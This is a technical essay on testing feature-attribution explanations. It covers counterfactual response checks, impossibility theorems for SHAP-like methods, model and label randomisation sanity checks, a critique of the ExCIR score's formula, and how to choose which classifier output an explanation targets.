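Sengupta and colleagues ran the check on their 6,000-sample vehicle dataset, using a gradient boosting model that predicts risk. Raising speed increased the average predicted risk sharply, raising brake pressure increased it mildly, and raising tyre pressure lowered it. They take these curves to confirm that ExCIR's attributions agree with domain intuition.

The directions of the curves can't confirm ExCIR's ranking, because its scores run from 0 to 1 and have no sign. A high score for tyre pressure would fit either a rise or a fall in risk. The ranking might imply an order, but the curves suggest the opposite order.

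| Feature | Response when raised | ExCIR rank | SHAP rank | LIME rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | sharp rise in risk | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Brake | mild rise in risk | 1 | 6 | 6 |

For this pair of features, the curves fit the SHAP and LIME rankings and contradict ExCIR's. Grouping the sensors makes the mismatch worse. The control group, which contains the brake, ranks first of six with a score of 0.428, and speed, the only feature in its group, ranks last with 0.114.

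Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The scores for brake (0.127) and speed (0.114) are close, but the order of the top eight features hardly changed when Sengupta and colleagues resampled the rows 100 times. The choice of step sizes is a more likely explanation, because "sharply" and "mildly" are comparable only if the nudges to speed and brake pressure were equally large relative to how much each normally varies.

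ExCIR's defenders could also say that a global dependence score was never meant to predict responses. But Sengupta and colleagues do claim that features with high scores produce the largest local responses. They base this on a theorem that, for a feature positively correlated with the output, limits the response to a small change of size δ:

|change in output| ≤ c × (ExCIR score) × |δ|

This is an upper limit. Even if c is the same for every feature, brake's limit is only about 11% higher than speed's, and either feature may respond by any amount below its limit. So the theorem doesn't imply that the feature with the higher score responds more.

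The definition of the score gives even less reason to expect it. Let D be the difference between a feature's average and the output's average, and let V be the sum of their variances. The formula that Sengupta and colleagues give then simplifies to:

ExCIR score = (D²/2) / (V + D²/2)

This expression does not depend on which feature value occurs with which output. Shuffling the feature's column would destroy any relationship with the output but leave both averages, both variances, and therefore the score unchanged. If the code follows the printed definition, there is no reason to expect the single-feature ranking to match the model's responses, and any agreement would be partly luck.

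Sengupta and colleagues ran a second response test on images of handwritten digits. They raised the five pixels that ExCIR ranked highest by steps of 0.02 to 0.16 and measured the movement in a weighted combination of the model's logits. The movement grew almost in proportion to the step, but this is little evidence about ExCIR. The model was a multinomial logistic regression, whose logits are linear in the pixels, so any pixel with an effect would produce a straight line. They also report that pixels with higher scores had steeper lines, which is the relevant evidence. A proper test of the ranking would also raise low-ranked pixels and check that the logits moved less.

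### Checking the model is different from checking the explanation

Comparing the vehicle curves with what drivers know tests the model rather than the ranking. If the model had learned that higher tyre pressure raises risk, even a faithful explanation would look wrong, as the highlighted snow does in the wolf and husky photographs.

Intuition can also justify opposite results. A mild rise in risk with brake pressure makes sense because people brake hard in dangerous situations, but a mild fall would have made sense too, because braking prevents collisions. A check that could accept either result is weak, so the tester should write down the expected response before running the model. If the explanation is under test, that expected response should come from the scores.

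### Correlated features make single changes unrealistic

Changing one feature by a realistic amount can still produce an unrealistic row. For example, adding 30 km/h to a car's speed without changing its gear or engine speed gives a combination that doesn't occur in real cars. The off-distribution objection to removing features therefore applies here too, although less severely for small steps.

Correlation also makes rankings harder to compare. Sengupta and colleagues gradually increased the correlation among the tyre sensors in their data generator and recorded how well the explainers' rankings agreed. SHAP and LIME continued to agree closely, while ExCIR agreed less and less with both. The researchers explain that SHAP and LIME divide credit among correlated sensors, whereas ExCIR tends to rank one representative sensor higher, and they recommend reporting a single score for something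 like "tire health".

The test shows only that the rankings diverge, not which one better matched the model's responses. Two explainers can also agree closely and both be wrong about the model. In another experiment, Sengupta and colleagues built data in which three blocks of correlated features carried strong, medium and weak signals. Both ExCIR and SHAP put the blocks in the right order when the scores were averaged within each block. This is better evidence because the right order was known, but it supports only the group scores.

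A tester can make the changes more realistic in several ways, such as moving the whole group together and comparing the response with the group's combined score. For example, a model might output 1 if any of a car's four tyres is underinflated and 0 otherwise. If all four are underinflated, correcting any one tyre doesn't change the output, so testing the tyres one at a time suggests that tyre pressure is irrelevant. Correcting all four lowers the output from 1 to 0. With normal pressure as its baseline, SHAP gives each tyre 0.25, and these scores add up to 1, which matches the drop in output.

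Another way is to make a conditional change, which changes one feature and sets the others to values that usually accompany the new one. The rows stay plausible, but the response now includes the effects of the other features. In the retraining example, the fourth feature, x4, equals x1 in every row, and the model ignores it. Lowering x4 by 1 and letting x1 follow lowers logit A by 3. This correctly describes what the model predicts for inputs with a lower x4, but it wrongly suggests that the model uses x4. Versions of SHAP that average over inputs sharing the present features' values can give x4 credit for the same reason, so a conditional change is the fair test for them. For versions that ignore correlations, the fair test is to change the feature alone.

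The tester can also change only one feature but choose its new value based on the other features. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show how much this choice matters. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted chance of default above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals they examined.

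One of these applicants had asked for $28,000, about $16,000 more than the average loan. Reducing the request to the average, with every other feature unchanged, would have reversed the refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced the average with the amount predicted for a similar approved applicant from this applicant's other features. That amount was $123 lower than the request, so the loan amount no longer counted as a reason for the refusal. The applicant's income was $9,065 below average but $32,568 below the level the same method predicted, and raising it to that level was enough to reverse the decision.

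SHAP's top feature therefore passes the check when its new value is the average, but fails when its new value is the amount expected for that applicant. The SHAP scores used averages as their baseline, so the first comparison is the fair test of them. The second is arguably more useful to the applicant.

### Correct scores can fail the check

Even with the right baseline and no correlation, an accurate attribution can fail. Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate this with small models in which every feature is 0 or 1. In the first, the model computes a score from three features:

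Y = A1 + A2 + 10 × A1 × A3 + 10 × A2 × A3

A system then makes a positive decision if Y is at least 1. All three features equal 1, so Y is 22. SHAP, with a baseline of 0, gives A1 and A2 a score of 6 each and A3 a score of 10. Yet setting A3 to 0 lowers Y to 2, so the decision stays positive. A3 never affects the decision, because it only adds to Y when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those is enough for a positive decision.

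The attribution passes if the tester records Y instead of the decision. Removing A3 lowers Y by 20, while removing A1 or A2 lowers it by 11, which matches SHAP's ranking. The failure in this case comes from comparing SHAP scores for Y with changes in the decision.

Explaining the decision itself doesn't solve the problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compute SHAP scores for the decisions of three different systems and get identical scores. The table compares these scores with the effect of removing each feature on its own.

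| System | Scores for A1, A2, A3 | Removals that reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The system above | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | none |
| Positive if A1 × A2 is at least 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A1 or A2 |
| A system with more complicated interactions | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A1, A2 or A3 |

The third system's score is A1 + A2 − 2A1A2 − A1A3 − A2A3 + 3A1A2A3. SHAP averages A3's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Adding A3 turns the decision positive in two orders, turns it negative in two others, and does nothing in the remaining two, so A3 gets 0, even though removing it from the actual input reverses the decision.

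Every score in the table is a correct SHAP value for the stated output and baseline. But a reader can't determine from these three numbers alone which removals would reverse the decision, because the same numbers are consistent with three different answers.

The problem also appears in the loan data. For one refused applicant, Fernández-Loría and colleagues let only the loan amount and income vary. SHAP gave each a score of 0.5, and changing either to the average would have reversed the refusal. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have needed to change both, but the scores would still have been 0.5 each.

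One partial remedy is to choose a baseline that matches the change of interest. In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) start from a counterfactual explanation and compute Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, between the original input and its changed version. In their example, a 20-year-old credit card applicant who earns $1,200 scores 0.2, below the approval threshold of 0.5. At 28 and with a salary of $4,000, the applicant would score 0.95. The method attributes 53.3% of the difference to salary and 46.7% to age.

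Ordinary SHAP scores can't be read this way, because they add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in the data, which may have little to do with the proposed change. With the counterfactual as the baseline, the contributions add up to the 0.75 that the two changes produce together. Even then, Meulemeester and colleagues point out that age has such a large effect only after the salary has gone up, so a tester who changed age alone would see a smaller response than they would expect from its 46.7%.

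### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for a large group of explainers, no way of reading the scores can guarantee better predictions of a model's responses than guessing. Sarpong and Commey cite them for a broader result, but the proof doesn't cover every attribution method.

The theorem applies to explainers that are both complete (the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline) and linear. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but the plain gradient isn't complete.

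The theorem concerns a reader who sees the scores for one input and wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes by at most δ. The reader must choose between two possibilities, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases. Let a be the reader's chance of being right when the output rises, and b the chance when it falls, each for the worst-case model of that kind. Then a + b can't exceed 1, which a reader can achieve by ignoring the scores and flipping a coin.

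The result depends on two conditions.

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes values farther away than δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models with any chosen behaviour near the input and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

A model with one feature v shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Compare two models:

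- f(v) = v
- f(v) = 3v up to v = 0.5, and 2 − v after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get a score of 1. But raising v from 1 to 1.1 increases the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9. If the second model followed 3 − 3v after v = 0.5, its output at 1 and its score would both be 0, even though it would respond to small changes there three times as strongly as the first model. The score depends on the model's output at the baseline, but the reader wants to know how the output changes near the input.

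Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical example of the mistake. Researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that values near zero were not enough to support that conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

Gradients don't have this weakness because they describe the model's behaviour at the input and don't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes, a gradient always distinguishes a feature the model responds to from one it doesn't. A realistic change can be much too large for this guarantee to apply.

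### How much the theorems matter in practice

The theorem describes a worst case, and training might never produce the models that case requires. Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

The first result is an average over very simple models of the form ax^n − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the input is 1. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time.

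Their other reply is an experiment that amounts to a counterfactual sanity check. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For each feature, they made 20 copies of an input, spread the feature's value over 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the model's average output for the half with higher values and the half with lower values. They checked whether a high score for the feature predicted a higher output in the upper half. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

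The experiment tests one reading of the scores, in which a larger score means that raising the feature raises the output. For SHAP, this reading ignores whether the feature is above or below its baseline, as the underinflated tyre example showed, so it may have caused some of the failures. The theorem covers every rule for reading the scores, including rules that account for the baseline. There is therefore strong evidence that the simple rule fails on trained networks, but the claim that every rule fails on them relies on the theorem's worst case.

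*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, and it contains a different impossibility result. It argues that Bilodeau and colleagues show only the unsurprising result that linear scores can't capture highly complex models, whereas attribution to single features already fails for simple functions with one group of correlated features. This contrast seems overstated, because Bilodeau and colleagues build their counterexamples from functions with few linear pieces and obtain their average result with one-feature polynomials. But the paper's positive claim, that group scores can succeed where single-feature scores fail, fits the example of the four tyres.

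### Attribution may be answering another question

A defender of SHAP can accept all of this. SHAP can correctly divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features without showing what will happen if someone changes one of them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also write that their criticism is "not an indictment" of importance scores, which "were not designed to explain system decisions".

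The reply successfully defends the method, but not the way many people use it. A loan applicant who learns that the loan amount mattered most will probably try asking for less. An engineer who sees a score of zero for a sensor may remove it. Both are predicting how the model's output will respond to a change, and a ranking that fails the check shouldn't be used for either purpose, even if every score is a correct attribution.

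Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then, if it concerns the model's responses, running the model on changed inputs. They argue that this brute-force approach can outperform more complicated explainers. It makes the ranking partly redundant, because a tester who has measured the response to every feature doesn't need scores to predict it. The ranking is still useful when there are too many features, or combinations of features, to try them all. The tester can then measure the responses for a random sample of features from the whole ranking, and rely on the order for the rest only if it holds in the sample.

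## Randomise the model or the data and see whether the ranking changes

Unlike the tests so far, which change the input, a randomisation check keeps the input and changes the model or its training data to see whether the explanation changes. If a network with random weights gets the same explanation as a trained one, the explanation can't depend on anything the trained network learned. The check needs no baseline value or prediction about how the output should respond.

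### The two original tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers. A saliency map shows an explanation as an image, with one score per pixel. Some popular explainers produced maps that closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data. A map can therefore show the clear outline of a bird and look convincing even if it contains no information about the classifier.

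The model randomisation test works as follows.

1. Explain the trained network's output for an input.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random ones, and compute the explanation again.
3. Work down through the network, randomising one more layer or block each time, until no learned weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original.

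A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others, which shows which layers the explanation depends on.

The data randomisation test leaves the weights to training but breaks the link between images and labels.

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images.
2. Train a new network with the same architecture until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing.
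3. Explain the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels, then compare the explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the second test with medical scans. If assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random doesn't change an explanation, it explains nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations between the two sets of scores, one with their signs and one without. The other two, from image processing, were the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two pictures, and the correlation between their histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges.

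The networks included Inception v3, a large classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

| Explainer | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Guided backpropagation | stays the same | changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |
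| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | signs change, but the object's shape remains | signs change, but the object's shape remains |

Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM combines the two. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test and that the two guided methods fail.

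### The similarity measure can decide the result

The results for Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. As Adebayo and colleagues randomised more of the network, the rank correlation between the old and new scores stayed high when they used absolute values, but fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers when they kept the signs.

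The input explains much of this. Under gradient × input, a pixel with a value of 0 scores 0 whatever the weights are. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0, as in a digit on a blank background, and randomisation makes the scores of the remaining pixels unrelated to the old ones. If pixels are ranked by absolute score, the blank ones tie for last place in both maps, which alone produces a rank correlation of 0.98. If the signs are kept and positive and negative scores are equally common, the blank pixels fall in the middle of the ranking and the correlation is 0.

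Two explanations may correlate highly only because both leave the background blank. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing only the pixels that could have received a non-zero score.

Chance agreement is a bigger concern with tabular data. If the weights for logit A in the three-feature model change from 3, 2 and 0 to random values, one draw in six will leave the features in the same order. When a model has few features, a tester should therefore randomise many times and compare the average similarity with the similarity expected by chance. Models built from decision trees have no weights to redraw in this way, so retraining them on shuffled labels is easier.

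### What a pass or a failure means

An explainer that returns random numbers passes both tests, because its scores change every time. An explainer that returns the correct scores with every sign reversed also passes. On logit A it would give −3, −2 and 0, and new weights would change those numbers as much as they change the correct ones. Passing shows that an explanation depends on the model or the labels, but not that it describes them correctly.

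Adebayo and colleagues treat failing the test as a reason to reject an explainer for particular tasks. Every explainer has some invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't affect its scores. An explainer whose scores don't depend on the learned weights can't help an engineer find faults in those weights, though it might still help outline objects in photographs.

Even a failure can be hard to interpret, because two different models may rely on the same features. A network that has memorised random labels for handwritten digits still has to tell the images apart by their strokes, because the images contain nothing else. A faithful explanation would therefore highlight the strokes both for this network and for one trained on the true labels. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the tasks in the original experiments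 confounded the results, and that some failures may therefore reflect the task rather than the explainer.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) object to using the test to rank explainers. They show that uninformative maps can easily score well, and that randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations in the layers below. Channels with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so even a good explanation should change only partly.

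*Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, proposes two fixes. One averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, so that noise improves an explainer's results less. The other replaces the similarity measure with a check of how much more complex the explanation becomes after the tester randomises the whole network.

Despite these criticisms, the check is still useful for finding explainers that ignore the model, provided that the two models being compared rely on different features. The criticisms give little support to the idea that the explainer whose scores change most is the best.

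### Shuffling a feature leaves ExCIR's printed score unchanged

ExCIR needs a different kind of randomisation because it computes a global score from a column of feature values and a column of model outputs, without using the model's internals. The simplest check is to record the outputs, shuffle the feature's column, and compute the score again. If the score measures dependence, it should fall to its value for unrelated features.

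Sengupta and colleagues define the score with a midpoint m, halfway between the feature's mean and the output's mean. For n rows:

score = n × [(feature mean − m)² + (output mean − m)²] / [Σ(feature value − m)² + Σ(output value − m)²]

In the vehicle example, this formula simplified to (D²/2) / (V + D²/2), where D is the difference between the two means and V is the sum of the two variances. Each mean is D/2 away from m, so the numerator is n × D²/2. Each column contributes n × (its variance + D²/4) to the denominator, for a total of n × (V + D²/2), and the n cancels.

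The supplement derives the same expression. Shuffling can't change the score because the expression contains no covariance, which measures whether high feature values occur with high outputs.

The table applies the formula to an output with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Feature | Mean | Variance | Correlation with output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of the output, plus 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
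| Unrelated feature | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated feature, plus 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |

Adding 5 to every value raises the score from 0 to 0.86, whether the feature is a copy of the output or is unrelated to it. Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin would change a score in the same way.

These results contradict a theorem in the same paper, which states that the score is 0 when the feature and output are independent and 1 when they are perfectly aligned. Under the printed formula, the score is 0 when the two means are equal and at least one of the columns varies. It is 1 only when the feature and output are constants with different values. The theorem is right that the score always lies between 0 and 1.

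Elsewhere the supplement uses formulas that do include covariance. Its proof that the score rises with alignment replaces the printed ratio with a squared, normalised covariance. It also defines the score for a single class as a squared correlation. In several other places it claims that, once the feature and output are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, the score becomes:

ρ² / (1 + ρ²)

where ρ is their correlation. But standardising makes both means 0, so D is 0 and the printed score is 0 for every feature, whatever the correlation. The argument that ExCIR's score rises with shared information relies on the same link to correlation, so it doesn't hold for the printed formula either.

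### The earlier and multi-output versions

The first version of ExCIR used a different formula. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, centre the feature and the output separately, by subtracting from each the midpoint between its lower and upper quartiles. They then multiply the two centred values in each row:

score = ½ × (1 + sum of the products / sum of their absolute values)

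The products depend on which feature value occurs with which output, so shuffling can change this score. The supplement to the later paper gives a five-row example with feature values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The next table shows the same values with the outputs rearranged.

| Outputs, in row order | Correlation | 2026 printed formula | 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1 |
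| 1.1, 0.9, 1.5, 0.8, 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | −0.95 | 0.43 | 0 |

The 2025 formula therefore passes the shuffle check, but sorting its scores from highest to lowest can mislead. A score of about 0.5 means no relationship and a score near 0 means a strong negative one, so a feature that strongly lowers the output will come last, below unrelated features. Sorting by distance from 0.5 would fix this.

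The 2026 version for models with several outputs uses covariance only to choose a weighted combination of the logits for each feature. It then applies the printed ratio to the feature and that combination. Shuffling the feature can change the score by changing the weights, but the score need not fall to 0. In the application to handwritten digits, the weights come from the covariances between the pixel and the logits. If shuffling reduced all these covariances to 0, the combination would be 0 for every image. An unstandardised feature with mean 5 and variance 1 would then score 12.5/13.5, or 0.93, despite having no relationship with any output.

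### Which formula produced the published results

The published numbers suggest that the experiments didn't all use the same formula. In one experiment, Sengupta and colleagues generated a feature X1, a nearly identical copy X2, and an unrelated noise feature X3, and set the target to X1 plus some noise. ExCIR ranked X1 first, X3 second and X2 last.

No formula that rises with squared correlation should produce this order. Any reasonable model of this target gives outputs that follow X1, and X2 is almost the same as X1, so X2 must correlate with the outputs far more strongly than X3 does. The 2025 formula would also put X2 well above X3. But all three features and the output have means close to 0, so the printed 2026 formula gives scores that are all close to 0, and random differences between the sample means can decide the order.

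Sengupta and colleagues attribute the noise feature's rank to suppressed model coefficients and numerical effects when the signal is weak. They take the experiment as evidence that ExCIR correctly gives less weight to redundant features. But the experiment doesn't show that ExCIR can recognise redundancy, because the method ranked noise above a near-copy of the most predictive feature.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. On synthetic data with linear relationships, ExCIR's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.979 with one based on canonical correlation. Canonical correlation finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The printed formula could match that ranking only by coincidence, for instance if the features most strongly related to the output also had means furthest from the output's mean.

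The vehicle results are harder to interpret. The ten highest single-feature scores all lie between 0.111 and 0.127. The printed formula would produce nearly equal scores if the sensor readings were standardised, because every feature would then have about the same mean and variance. Correlations that are all about equally weak could also produce this narrow range. A separate table of confidence intervals lists the brake's average score as 0.392 instead of 0.127, which suggests that either the formula or the scaling differed.

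Sengupta and colleagues have released their code, so a user can test any version by scoring a feature, shuffling its column and scoring it again. If the score doesn't change, the ranking shouldn't be used to decide which features are related to the model's output. Retraining on ExCIR's top EEG features gave better accuracy, but this doesn't remove the concern, because a score can produce a useful set of features without measuring their relation to the output.

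### Changing the model could give a misleading pass

A score based only on means and variances can pass a model randomisation test for the wrong reason. Suppose feature P has a mean of 0, feature Q has a mean of 2, the output has a mean of 0.2, and all three have a variance of 1. The printed formula gives Q a score of 0.45 and P a score of 0.01. If randomising the weights moves the output's mean to 1.8 and leaves its variance at 1, the two scores swap and the ranking reverses, even though it never contained any information about how the model used either feature.

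The data randomisation test is more likely to expose the problem. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how many examples each class has, so a classifier that has memorised the shuffled labels still predicts each class about as often on its training data as one trained on the original labels. The mean and variance of their outputs on those data should therefore be similar, and the printed formula would rank the features in much the same order.

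### When stability looks like insensitivity

Sengupta and colleagues count stable rankings as one of ExCIR's strengths. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.13% to 89.85%, while ExCIR's ranking of the image patches had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the original ranking at every noise level.

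This result suits users who want an explanation to withstand slight noise, but stability under small changes is evidence of quality only if the explanation also changes when the model does. An explainer that always returned the same list would do equally well. Under the printed formula, the ranking would barely move even if the patches were irrelevant, because noise with a mean of 0 leaves each patch's mean almost unchanged and adds about the same small amount to every variance.

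Another experiment nearly tests that by accident. In preliminary runs on CIFAR-10, Sengupta and colleagues also trained the classifier on only 20% to 50% of the data. Accuracy was between 41.5% and 47.3%, compared with 59.7% for the main preliminary model. The weaker models' rankings still had rank correlations above 0.997 with the main model's ranking.

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that ExCIR captures robust relationships that don't depend strongly on the amount of training data. Models trained on parts of the same dataset may well rely on the same patches, in which case a faithful ranking would stay the same. But an explainer that ignored the models would also give an unchanged ranking. Comparing the rankings with those for a network trained on shuffled labels would be a better test, especially on images where the useful patches differ from the ones that stand out.

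## Decide which output the explanation is about

A correct ranking can fail a test when the explainer scores one output and the tester measures another, as happened with the three-feature model. The tester should therefore decide which output the explanation is about before running any test.

### Why a model has several outputs

The choice of target depends partly on how the outputs are related.

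- A multi-class classifier picks one class from a list. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so one class can gain only if others lose. A language model choosing its next token is a classifier of this kind, with one class for every token in its vocabulary.
- A multi-label classifier answers several yes-or-no questions about one input, such as which diseases a scan shows. Each label usually gets its probability from its own logit, so a patient can have a high probability of two diseases at once.
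- A model with several regression targets predicts several quantities, such as temperature and rainfall. Averaging a feature's scores over these outputs gives a result that depends on the units.
- A multi-task model mixes different kinds of output, such as a person's age and sex, predicted from the same blood sample.

The choice is hardest for multi-class classifiers, because their outputs compete.

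### Five targets for a classifier

| Target output | Question it answers | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | What raised or lowered the raw score for A? | Tracing the model's calculation, or when other software uses the logit |
| One probability | What made the model more or less confident in A, given the other classes? | People act on the probability |
| Difference between two logits | Why A rather than B? | One rival matters, such as the runner-up or the class a user expected |
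| Final label | Which features determine whether A wins? | Only the decision has consequences |
| Summary over all outputs | Which features move the outputs in general? | Getting an overview before a closer look |

The next table gives the SHAP scores for each target in the three-feature model, with a baseline of 0.

| Target output | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of A | 0.237 | 0.426 | −0.102 |
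| A minus B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Label (1 if A wins, otherwise 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average absolute score over the three logits | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Feature x1 ranks first for logit A, second for the probability, and last by size for A minus B. It ranks first again in the summary because it adds 3 to both A and B. Each of these scores is correct for its target.

The label scores are the least informative. They depend on how the system breaks ties, since A and B tie when only x1 is present. The table counts that tie as a loss for A; counting it as a win would change the scores to 0.33, 0.83 and −0.17. Gradients don't work for labels either, because a very small change almost never alters the winner, so nearly every gradient is 0.

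The target must stay the same while the explainer removes features. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) defines its scores for images using the logit of one chosen class for every masked copy, even when the model predicts a different class for that copy. An explainer that recorded the highest logit instead would switch from A to B when it removed x2, and x2's score would mix the two classes.

### A shared shift changes the logits but not the predictions

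Suppose we add −3x1 to every logit in the model:

A = 2x2

B = x3

C = 1.5 − 3x1

The differences between the logits stay the same, so the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every input. But x1's contribution to logit A falls from 3 to 0, so an explanation of logit A ranks x1 first in the old model and assigns it zero attribution in the new one.

The summary over the logits is also unreliable. This shift lowers x1's average score from 2 to 1, though x1 still ranks first. Adding 5x2 to each of the original logits instead raises x2's average to 5.67 and moves x2 into first place, again without changing the probabilities.

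Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, explain that adding any single function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the usual training loss or its gradient. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier. The altered classifier adds the same amount to every logit, based on the units at one corner of a late layer. Grad-CAM maps meant to locate a soccer ball are strongly distorted when they explain the logit but unchanged when they explain the probability.

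That demonstration needed a deliberate alteration, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks contain large shared shifts. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that training happens to bring this model close to the real data. In their experiments, improving the match made gradient explanations better and reducing it made them worse. If they are right, a logit gradient may reflect what a typical image of the class looks like more than how the network separates that class from others.

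They therefore recommend that pixel-removal tests measure probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. The explainer should then target the same quantity. This advice applies to softmax classifiers. In a multi-label model that computes a separate probability from each logit, adding −3x1 to every logit would change the predictions, so the new explanation would describe a real difference.

### Why A rather than B?

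Subtracting one logit from another removes any shift they share. Explaining the difference also answers the kind of question people often have in mind, which *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases as "Why P, rather than Q?" For A minus B, x1, x2 and x3 score 0, 2 and −1, which add up to the gap of 1 between the logits. So x2 favours A, x3 favours B, and x1 favours neither.

The feature ranking depends on which rival A is compared with. For A minus C, the scores are 3, 2 and 0, so x1 ranks first. This is because x1 raises both A and B above C, though it doesn't separate A from B. A contrastive explanation of A is therefore incomplete unless it names the rival.

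If the existing explainer is linear, as SHAP is, the tester can subtract B's scores from A's and doesn't need a new explainer. *Shapley in Context* (2026) does this with class probabilities, a slightly different target. For P(A) minus P(B), x1 scores 0.047 instead of 0, because x1 lowers C's probability and A gains more of that probability than B does.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the logit difference to score concepts, which are patterns extracted automatically from a network's activations. To get a global profile, it averages the scores over many inputs, once with their signs and once as absolute values. Opposite effects can cancel in the signed average, as they can in average responses to a changed feature.

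### A probability combines all the contrasts

The gradient of a probability is a weighted sum of contrasts with every other class:

gradient of P(A) = P(A) × Σ P(k) × (gradient of logit A − gradient of logit k)

The sum runs over every class k except A. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM maps, before the step that discards negative values. For x1 in the three-feature model, the calculation is:

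0.715 × [0.263 × (3 − 3) + 0.0216 × (3 − 0)] = 0.046

The contrast with B has about 12 times the weight of the contrast with C because B is about 12 times as probable. The other two gradients are 0.407 for x2 and −0.188 for x3, so the gradient ranks x3 above x1 by size, while SHAP reverses that order. SHAP also reflects changes near the baseline, where C has a probability of 0.69 and x1 greatly reduces it.

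Because a class's probability depends on all its rivals, removing class B from the model would raise the probability of A from 0.715 to 0.971, while logit A would stay at 5. Sengupta and colleagues cite this dependence on the set of labels, along with sensitivity to calibration, as reasons to prefer logits or well-calibrated class scores.

The gradients also nearly disappear when the model is almost certain. At P(A) = 0.999, the rivals' weights sum to 0.001. This doesn't necessarily change how the features rank for one input, but confident predictions would contribute almost nothing to an average over a dataset. Using the logarithm of the probability divides the gradient by P(A), which helps when P(A) is close to 0 but makes little difference when it is close to 1.

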